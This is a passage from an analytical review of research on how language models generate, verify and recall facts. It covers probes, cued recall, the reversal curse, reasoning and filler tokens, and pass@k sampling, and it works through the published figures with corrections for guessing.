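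The last standard in the table is the most useful for claims about what people could get out of a model. It gives the guesser no extra credit, because no adjustment would help him, and it credits Qwen with what it can do after a simple adjustment. That credit should still be modest, because 81% on a two-option test is 62% after correction for guessing. The 81% also covers the whole set of problems, so it doesn't show which of the 1,200 conclusions the model could judge and which it got right by luck. Whoever makes the adjustment also has to fit it on questions other than the scored ones, since otherwise they are using the answer key.

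An outsider often can't see the scores needed to move a closed model's threshold, but anyone can put four worked examples in a prompt.

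## Verifying answers that the model does not produce

Verification resembles recognition more closely than an answer's place in the output ranking does, because the evaluator puts a proposed answer in the prompt for the model to judge, whereas a model ranking its answers hasn't been shown one. Ranked answers also compete, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. If a question has two right answers, a higher probability for one leaves less for the other, but a student who has just recognised "treason" can still recognise "theft".

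If ranking and verification measured the same ability, a model would accept the answers it ranks high and reject the ones it ranks low.

### Ranking an answer and accepting it

In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this on small open models and gave each candidate answer two scores. The generation score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model continues the question with the answer's first token. The verification score is log(P(yes) / P(no)), where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the prompt asks whether the answer is right. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

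For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between how readily the model produces an answer and how firmly it accepts that answer was 0.76 on questions about categories (such as whether a bee is an insect) and 0.58 on synonyms. Some of that agreement arises because both scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Among right answers alone, the correlation was 0.55 for categories and 0.33 for synonyms. For trivia questions it was only 0.19, so one score is a poor guide to the other there.

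The two scores can disagree in either direction. Gemma answered that a poodle is a mammal, but it gave "mammal" a low probability as a completion of "A poodle is a kind of", because "dog" is a more natural completion. For olives, "fruit" was the most probable completion, but Gemma answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to rank answers in the same order when verifying them as when generating them. They report closing the gap between the two rankings by 31.8% on average, but this figure is a rise of 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Better agreement didn't always mean better answers. On trivia, Gemma's correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and the share whose first token ranked in its top 100 fell from 89% to 45%.

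### Counting pairs in the right order

Gekhman and colleagues provide a way to compare verification with ranking on the same answers. They list right and wrong answers to a question, score each one, and count the pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

If K is 1, every right answer scores above every wrong one, and they call this perfect knowledge of the fact. Any score will do. They call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and they tried three of these:

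- the probability of the whole answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model chooses "correct" over "incorrect" when shown the answer

The internal score comes from a probe trained to predict whether the answer is right. Of the four scores, only P(True) has the model itself verify the answer. The model never receives the probe's prediction.

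They used about 1,700 questions per model, asking whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Each question has one answer, which is hard to guess. For each question, they drew 1,000 sampled answers and one greedy answer, had another model grade them, and added the expected answer if it was missing. The sampled wrong answers are demanding lures because the model itself tends to give them.

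For the Volvo B58, the list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer from Gemma 2 9B's list | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
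| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Ranked by probability, "Volvo" is above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" is above none of them, so K is 3/8. Ranked by P(True), "Volvo Buses" is above three wrong answers and tied with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" is above two. Ties don't count, so K is 5/8.

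"Volvo Buses" thus goes from last place to joint first when the evaluator presents it. This resembles a person recognizing a name she couldn't recall, but Gemma also gave "BMW" a P(True) of 0.941. If a P(True) above 0.5 counts as acceptance, Gemma accepted both right answers and two of the four wrong ones. A person who circled both Shaw and Ibsen as the author of *Pygmalion* would have failed the recognition test.

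The probe's perfect ordering should also be treated with caution. Its highest score was only 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. The probe also scored "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". A random ordering of the six would put both right answers on top one time in fifteen, so this result on a single question is weak evidence.

The averages are more convincing. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on four types of question, and P(True) did better than both other external scores in all twelve cases. This is direct evidence that a model's judgement of a presented answer contains information that its output ranking lacks.

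The probe did better still, scoring an average of 40% higher than the best external score. This gap is relative, so an external K of 0.50 would correspond to an internal K of 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5% for Qwen3 32B.

The best external score was always P(True), which already measures how well the models verify answers. The 40% gap is therefore what a trained classifier adds to the models' own judgements, not the difference between the knowledge they encode and the answers they generate. Llama's gap is small partly because its own judgements were fairly good.

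A different prompt might shrink the gap. By the researchers' definition, knowledge is hidden only if the internal score outperforms every possible external one, but they tested only three. They measured P(True) with a single prompt wording and didn't let the model reason first. The misplaced threshold to which Villuri and colleagues attribute most hidden knowledge can't explain this result, but the lack of reasoning might.

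The probe could also have learned facts from its own training instead of reading them from the model. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on questions about other people and products. In a check with Qwen3 32B, classifiers that saw only the words of the question and answer were right about 50% of the time, which is chance. The probe was right 64% of the time, so it reads some information from the model but is still often wrong.

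### Right answers that never appeared

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample. Stricter conditions held for 7.2% of questions: no sample was right, the model gave the expected answer a probability below 0.01, and K was 1.

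Luck would produce some of these cases, mainly on questions with few candidate answers. Random scoring ranks a single right answer above n wrong ones with probability 1 / (n + 1), which is 20% for four wrong answers. Most lists were probably much longer. The researchers' counts of marked answers imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question about spouses, which puts the chance below 0.5% for a list of that length.

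Marking errors are unlikely to explain the result either. If the marking model had marked right answers as wrong, the claim that none appeared among the samples would be false. The researchers checked 1,080 answers by hand, including 540 that the model had marked wrong, and found no right answers among those 540.

Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. But a person in that state recognizes the word when someone offers it, whereas in these cases a probe identified the correct answer. The model itself might have rejected that answer or accepted several wrong ones along with it. The 9% is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge, which is weaker than recognition. It is also of limited use to an evaluator who can only choose among sampled answers, because someone had to supply the correct one.

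### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside the companies that train language models knows how often a particular fact appeared in a finished model's training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models what cures the disease and, separately, whether Hoibalbali does. The training included neither kind of question.

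All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce the answers. For a while, a model could verify facts well above chance but produce almost no right answers. This gap usually closed with more training, although Phi-4 Mini's remained throughout. Meanwhile, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily without revealing the gap.

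When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, the models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented answers. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. So a model could verify a fact but not produce it during two periods, first while learning the fact and later while forgetting it.

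This result fits the comparison with human memory well, but the test favoured verification. To produce "Hoibalbali", a model has to spell out a name it has seen in only a few sentences, whereas the verification question contains the name. Standing's students had the same difficulty with nonsense syllables, which they recognised far more often than they recalled.

The lures were also fairly easy to reject. Davidson and colleagues made false statements by pairing an invented item with a real one, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. A model could reject that pairing because the two had never appeared together, without recalling which disease Hoibalbali cures. They avoided pairing two invented items because such a statement would have no clear truth value, but a drug and a disease from two different invented facts would have made a harder test. Early verification may therefore resemble the familiarity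 of Mandler's man on the bus.

In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced each original answer with a new one and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the models never saw a sentence saying that the old answer was wrong. Accepting both answers is reasonable for some facts, since one drug can cure two diseases, but it is a mistake when only one answer can be true.

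The weekly US singles chart is such a case, because only one song can be at number three in a given week. Davidson and colleagues asked then-recent GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models to verify chart positions. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The difference was largest when the two weeks were adjacent. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was about the same for earlier and later weeks, so the model may simply have been unsure of the dates.

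### Settling an argument about a basketball score

The same researchers asked the models for the final scores of professional basketball games. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the true scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the false ones.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and they ask the model to judge each of their answers. If the two judgements are independent, the possible results are:

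| The model accepts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both scores | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Neither score | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The model accepts exactly one score in 73% of cases, and that score is right about 97% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, Alice and Bob still have no answer. If they toss a coin in those cases, Alice wins 84% of the time overall.

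Asking for the score directly would work better than the coin flip Davidson and colleagues compare it to. A basketball score has many possible values, so producing the right one half the time is far better than chance. Alice and Bob could ask for the score and see whose answer it matches. Half the time the model gives Alice's score and she wins. If its wrong answers never match Bob's, they toss a coin the rest of the time, and Alice wins 75% overall. Verification raises her chances from 75% to 84%, a useful gain but much smaller than one from 50% to 84%.

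Allowing for guesses has an even larger effect on the averages across basketball scores, share prices and lottery numbers. A model that knows nothing can get 50% on verification by guessing but almost nothing on generation. The last column corrects the verification figures that Davidson and colleagues report, by subtracting the share of wrong judgements from the share of right ones:

| Model | Generation | Verification | Verification corrected for guessing |
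|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

After correction, the gap almost disappears. The scores are roughly what we would expect if each model could verify only the facts it could produce and guessed about the rest. A model that reasons before it answers might do this, by recalling the score and comparing it with the one in the question.

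The averages may hide real gaps for particular kinds of fact. The basketball figures from around 2013 still show a gap after correction, with 68% for verification and 50% for generation. The correction also ignores partial knowledge, such as a rough idea of the score. Even so, the raw difference between 73% and 45% is not evidence that GPT 5.4 recognises many facts that it can't recall.

### Why accepting wrong answers matters

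An evaluator searching through a model's lower-ranked answers usually has many more wrong answers than right ones, whereas Alice and Bob have one of each. Suppose there are twenty candidates, one of them right, and the model again accepts 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. On average it accepts 0.80 right answers and 19 × 0.12 = 2.28 wrong ones, so only about 26% of the answers it accepts are right. With one wrong answer for each right one, 87% would be right.

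The 12% is probably too low for this purpose. Davidson and colleagues made their false scores by randomly changing the true ones by up to ten points. A model is likely to have more trouble rejecting its own wrong answers, as Gemma did with "BMW".

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems from experts. o3 answered 20% of them correctly and judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. Most of those answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected all of them would have been more accurate than o3. Nie and colleagues nevertheless take the results as evidence that verifying hard answers is easier than producing them.

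The same problem affects their more detailed comparison of judging methods. Their figures imply that 65 of the 500 answers in it were right, so rejecting all of them would have been 87% accurate. Their best method was 85.4% accurate. It put each answer through repeated checks by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 and required both models to approve it. Working back from the published figures gives a clearer picture:

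| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 13% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, repeated checks | 25% | 6% | 40% |

Claude accepted nearly every answer, so its 91% is almost no evidence of whether it could tell right answers from wrong ones. The model o3 accepted right answers about 34 percentage points more often than wrong ones, which is equivalent to correcting its judgements for guessing. This is more than the 20% it answered correctly, so o3 does seem to have been better at verifying than at answering, but by much less than 65% against 20% suggests. The repeated checks rejected most wrong answers, but they also rejected three-quarters of the right ones.

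Nie and colleagues then tried an o3-based judge on 500 unanswered questions from the website Stack Exchange. The judge passed answers to 144 of them. People checked 91 of these and found right answers to only 10. A common fault was citing references that don't exist.

Asking a second model is of limited help because models tend to make the same mistakes. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17% of the time, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Raising GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its acceptance of true statements from 71% to 91%, but also increased its acceptance of false ones from 46% to 57%. Testing it only on true statements would have shown a large improvement and missed the additional errors.

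### When verification is no easier than generation

Verifying an answer can be easier than producing one when the answer can be checked step by step. A Hamiltonian cycle, for example, is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is simple, but finding one may require a huge search. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to tell valid routes from invalid ones. It ranked the valid route above the invalid one in 99.3% of new pairs but produced no valid routes itself.

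The score they used comes from the model's output probabilities, but it differs from the output ranking:

score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. Suppose training raises the probability of a valid route from one in a trillion to one in 100 billion, and lowers the probability of an invalid route from 1% to 0.1%. The valid route now has the higher score, because its probability rose while the other's fell, but the model is still 100 million times more likely to write the invalid one. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can become a good verifier in this way without becoming a good generator.

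A model can't check most facts this way. Nothing in the name "Hoibalbali" shows which disease it cures, so the model has to rely on what it stored in training both to produce the name and to judge it. Seeing the name can still help, since it lets the model use associations from the answer back to the question. But this helps only if the model stored something about the fact, though not well enough to produce the name.

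Davidson and colleagues use this to explain an apparent counterexample. They report that Song and colleagues found no gap between producing and verifying answers for Qwen 2 on Natural Questions, a set of real questions from Google users. They suggest that the model had seen these facts often enough to learn to do both. If so, Qwen 2 should have produced most of the answers correctly. If it did not, a simpler explanation is that it could verify only the answers it could produce.

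West and colleagues found the opposite gap in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), which described tasks on which models were better at generating than at verifying. Later work has narrowed the question but not fully settled it. Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often models accept their own answers. Rodriguez and colleagues extended the comparison to answers that a model is unlikely to give, and the olive example shows that the paradox can occur with a simple fact. Davidson and colleagues argue that West's tasks differed in kind from factual questions and that the two gaps may have different causes.

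Skill at answering questions does not reliably predict skill at judging answers. In tests by Nie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but was worse at judging answers when given a simple prompt.

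## Cues and reasoning that recover missed facts

Cued recall is better evidence that a fact is stored than a correct answer to a verification question, because the model has to produce the fact instead of being shown it. The same was true for the students in Toronto. For a language model, the cue can be a passage that leads up to the fact or text that the model writes before it answers.

### Ten questions about each fact

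Calderon and colleagues compared how well models produce a fact with and without such a passage. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the ten questions begin with the article's text up to the missing name, typically about 100 words. One has the model continue the sentence after "bassist", and the other asks who the bassist was. The next four leave out the passage. Two of them ask for the bassist given the band, in different wordings. The researchers call these direct questions because they follow the order of the article. The other two are reverse questions, which ask for the band given the bassist. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the four questions without the passage.

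The researchers put the questions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without reasoning, and drew eight answers each time. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. Two definitions follow:

- A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions with the passage, without reasoning.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four open questions without the passage.

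One success is enough to count a fact as encoded, because producing it anywhere suggests that it is stored. The standard for counting a fact as known is stricter, because someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is put. The researchers didn't allow reasoning in the encoding test, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, an encoded fact is available, and a known fact is also accessible from the question alone.

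Combining the two definitions gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
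| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025, had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models now get facts wrong mainly because they can't recall what they have encoded.

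### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Passing at least one of two questions is easier than passing four out of four. If a model passes any question with a probability of 0.9, whether or not it sees the passage, and the results are independent, it passes at least one of two questions for 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and all four for 66% (0.9⁴). The definitions would then show a gap of 33 points even though the passage made no difference. Results for questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

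A fairer comparison uses questions with the same answer. Both the questions with the passage and the direct questions ask for Bobby Paterson. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered both wordings of the direct question for 83% of the facts it had encoded. It missed the other 17%, about half of the 35% it missed under the full definition. The remaining misses come from requiring it to answer the reverse questions too. Wording had little effect. The researchers made 104 comparisons between formal and conversational versions of the questions and found no significant difference.

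### Questions asked in reverse

A model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but not which famous band played its first gig there. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in a 2024 paper. In the new results, GPT-5 answered 83% of the direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of the reverse ones.

In the multiple-choice versions, by contrast, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Guessing can't explain the models' success, since random guessing among four options would get five or more of eight answers right less than 3% of the time. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link between the two names in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

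However, a forward link from band to bassist is enough to produce this result. Given four bands, a model can check whether each one leads to Bobby Paterson. Without the options, it has no band to start from. Hanley explained recognition failure in word pairs by a similar difference between forward and backward steps. Some options are also easy to rule out. One of the wrong options in the Paterson question is Friends Again, which the question has already named as the other members' former band.

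Either way, the model has stored something that lets it pick the right band. If it could list some likely bands, it could check them without anyone supplying options. Reasoning gives it a chance to do this. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

### Does the passage give the answer away?

The definition of encoding depends on the passage cueing the answer without supplying it. Calderon and colleagues say that the passage does not reveal the answer. They had a Gemini model choose which item to remove from each article and told it to avoid anything easy to guess. For example, it was not supposed to remove "South Africa" from a sentence saying that an airline is based in Johannesburg.

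But the passage also had to point to a single answer, and the more it narrows the possibilities, the easier the answer is to guess. The instructions include worked examples, which are not among the 2,150 facts. One recommends removing "tennis player" from a description of Liam Broady as "a British professional tennis player". Someone who had never heard of Broady might still guess those words.

Tulving and Pearlstone could use published norms to estimate how often a category name alone would prompt a list word. The equivalent here would be how often a model completes a passage correctly when it has never seen the fact, which an evaluator could estimate with articles about events after the model's training ended. Results from the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, are a rough substitute. It passed at least one passage question for only 14% of the facts, so most passages don't give the answer away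 to a weak model. A stronger model has more background knowledge and will guess better.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), a paper on privacy, proposes a stricter standard. It counts a completion as memorised only if the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the target is short. This would exclude an email address that a model could assemble from a name in the prompt, but not "South Africa" after "Johannesburg", because the two share almost no text even though the city implies the country. The problem with the Wikipedia passages is mostly that the prompt implies the answer without sharing its text.

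Guessing could also affect the results for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of pages with facts from the most visited fifth:

| Gemini 3 Pro, without reasoning | Most visited pages | Least visited pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalled, of those encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

They take this to mean that the model has stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but has more trouble recalling them. Earlier work had attributed failures on rare facts to a lack of storage. The difference in encoding might be small partly because the rate for popular facts is already close to 100%, and partly because a passage can help the model guess facts about obscure subjects too. Still, 63% is well below 94.5%, and it seems unlikely that Gemini guessed all the missing facts from the passage.

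Even a fact that the model has certainly stored may be hard to use. The passage reproduces the text from which the model probably first learned the fact, so by the encoding specificity principle it is about as good a cue as possible. But a user could probably supply the hundred words before Bobby Paterson's name only by already having the article.

### What happens when the model reasons first

Reasoning can supply a cue without the article. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference supports the claim that the models had stored the first group of facts, although facts that are easy to guess from a passage may also be easier to work out by reasoning. The figures also slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning, because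 they count the facts a model gained by reasoning but not the few it lost.

A model might also seem to recover facts because reasoning makes its answers more varied, so a right one turns up more often by luck. The researchers checked whether reasoning made the models right more consistently across the eight answers. It did for most models trained to reason. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to reason but only told to, gave at least one right answer more often but were consistently right less often, so reasoning worked more like extra guesses for them.

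Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning greatly improved a model's score on ordinary trivia. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 45.2% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. To prevent reasoning, they made the model answer after an empty reasoning section, which may have put a model trained to reason at a disadvantage. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score to 61.2%. Further training that rewarded correct trivia answers raised it to 70.0% without that phrase. The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and often just reached the right answer sooner.

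These questions need no calculation, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why it does, using three models that can answer with or without reasoning and two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult factual questions on many subjects. EntityQuestions has simpler wording, and the study used the same four types of question from it as *Inside-Out*. Reasoning improved both single answers and coverage over as many as 100 samples. It didn't help noticeably more with questions that required several steps, although SimpleQA-Verified had fewer than 100 of these.

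### Filler text that helps

Reasoning may help a model recover missed facts by giving it more computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer allows more computation on the answer, whatever those tokens are.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think," repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning, and had the model answer again. The share of single answers that were right rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

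The model might simply do better in its reasoning mode, perhaps because it had more practice in that mode during training. To test this, the researchers also tried the sentence just once in the same mode. This helped less than repeating it, so length matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, but performance declined from about 4,000 tokens onwards.

The researchers report accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% for ordinary reasoning in a separate analysis. If those figures are comparable, filler alone produced about three-quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine-tenths on EntityQuestions. These shares are larger than the paper's emphasis on the content of reasoning suggests. But the paper's main measure is coverage over many samples, and on that measure filler never matched real reasoning.

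The improvement from the filler "Let me think." has only a loose parallel in people. Roediger and Thorpe found that people recall more when they have more time, but those people were presumably searching their memories throughout. The filler contains nothing related to the missed fact, so the improvement doesn't count as cued recall.

### Facts that serve as cues

The model's own reasoning often contains related facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.

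Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or stated the answer. They then switched reasoning off and gave the model the remaining facts with the question. For the question about Nepal, those facts didn't identify the tenth king, but the model now answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of similar length, it named the seventh king.

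On both sets of questions, the facts helped considerably more than filler of about the same length. When the researchers put the list of facts where the reasoning normally goes, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore matters, and the model can produce useful cues for itself. Nickerson cued himself in much the same way when he went from "Elliott" to "Cellier" and eventually to "Hilda".

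Some of these lists may have given the model the answer itself. The researchers removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but they deliberately kept other mentions of it. A list might therefore include the right name in a different context, and the model would only have to select it, which is closer to recognition than to cued recall. Removing every mention of the answer would show how much of the benefit remains, although it would also remove some legitimate cues.

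### When the model invents its cues

A model can also make up the facts it uses as cues. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash itself check each fact, this time with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of that difference probably comes from the questions. An obscure subject makes both false facts and wrong answers more likely, even if neither causes the other. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, and those with false facts still tended to do worse, but by much less. Choosing only attempts that mentioned facts would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%. Also requiring every fact to be correct would have raised it to 31.3%. Even that extra gain of about one point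 may not come entirely from avoiding false facts, because an attempt that starts from the wrong person will tend to produce both false facts and a wrong answer. To measure the harm directly, an experimenter would have to insert false facts into otherwise good reasoning.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) shows how an invented cue can mislead a model. GPT-OSS-20B was asked when a researcher received an honour. It declined to answer after a little reasoning, but when it reasoned for longer it suggested "maybe in 2005", made up supporting evidence and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Nickerson's search, by contrast, succeeded because he could tell that "Elliott" was wrong.

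### Why more reasoning sometimes adds nothing

Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort from low to medium did not help models produce facts. GPT 5.4 stayed at 45% and Gemini 3 Flash at 62%, while GPT 5.4 mini went from 30% to 31% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 65% to 64%. They conclude that increasing effort is not a viable way to improve recall of facts, which seems to contradict the other studies.

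However, Gekhman and colleagues compared answers with reasoning on and off, whereas Davidson and colleagues never switched it off. Both results can be right if the first few hundred tokens of reasoning provide most of the benefit.

Zhao and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They tested 14 models at several levels of effort, partly on SimpleQA, the set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes. Most did not improve consistently as effort increased. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at the highest level as at the lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. They note, however, that some reasoning can still be better than none. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that benefited from filler, improved by over 6% on SimpleQA when its limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because it had enough room to finish its reasoning. It gained nothing more at 2,048.

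The kind of fact may matter too. Davidson and colleagues asked for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers on particular dates. Listing other lottery draws doesn't lead to the one in question in the way that listing the kings of Nepal leads towards the tenth, and a basketball score has few associations that could serve as cues. Models can still recover some numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington was inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but corrected it to 2018 after either reasoning or filler. That is only one example, and the first answer was already close.

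Zhao and colleagues also argue from information theory that reasoning can't add information about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, beyond what the model already contains. This is true of a fixed model with no outside sources, but it only sets an upper limit. A model that has stored a fact but can't recall it is below that limit, and reasoning can help it get closer. Reasoning can't help with a lottery draw the model never stored.

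Differences in how the studies measured success explain less of the disagreement. Davidson and colleagues scored single answers, while Gekhman and colleagues were mainly interested in coverage. But single answers also improved in the Gekhman study.

More reasoning can also make models less cautious. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B gave many more wrong answers on SimpleQA, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. An evaluator who counts only right answers would miss this increase in errors.

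None of these studies tested models on basketball scores with reasoning switched off. If the benefit of reasoning comes early and then levels off, switching reasoning from off to low should raise the share of correct scores. If scores lack useful cues, the same change should make little difference beyond any benefit from the extra computation.

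## Sampling many answers and choosing one

Cues and reasoning change the probabilities of a model's answers. An evaluator can also leave those probabilities alone and draw more answers from them. The same samples then give three different scores:

- average accuracy, the share of all samples that are right
- accuracy after selection, the share of questions answered correctly once some method has chosen one sample for each
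- coverage, the share of questions with at least one right sample

If a model answers one question 100 times and is right twice, its average accuracy is 2%. The samples cover the question, because at least one of them is right. Accuracy after selection depends on whether the selection method picks one of the two right answers.

The evaluator may also want to know the coverage for ten samples. Looking only at the first ten would make the result depend on where the two right answers happened to fall. The standard estimator, which Chen Yang (2026) sets out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, uses every possible set of ten instead:

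pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples, c is the number of right ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of sets that contain no right answer. With n = 100, c = 2 and k = 10,

1 − C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.19

Putting the observed 2% into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18. This shortcut gives results that are too low on average because the observed rate is only an estimate, and overestimates raise the result by less than underestimates lower it. The estimator is unbiased if the samples are independent.

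Coverage for a whole test depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Llama 3 8B solved them 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

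### From 1,000 samples to one answer

Gekhman and colleagues tried several ways of choosing among their 1,000 sampled answers per question. These are averages for the three models in their main experiment:

| How they chose the answer | Right |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Highest score from the probe | 23.7% |
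| Perfect selector | 44.3% |
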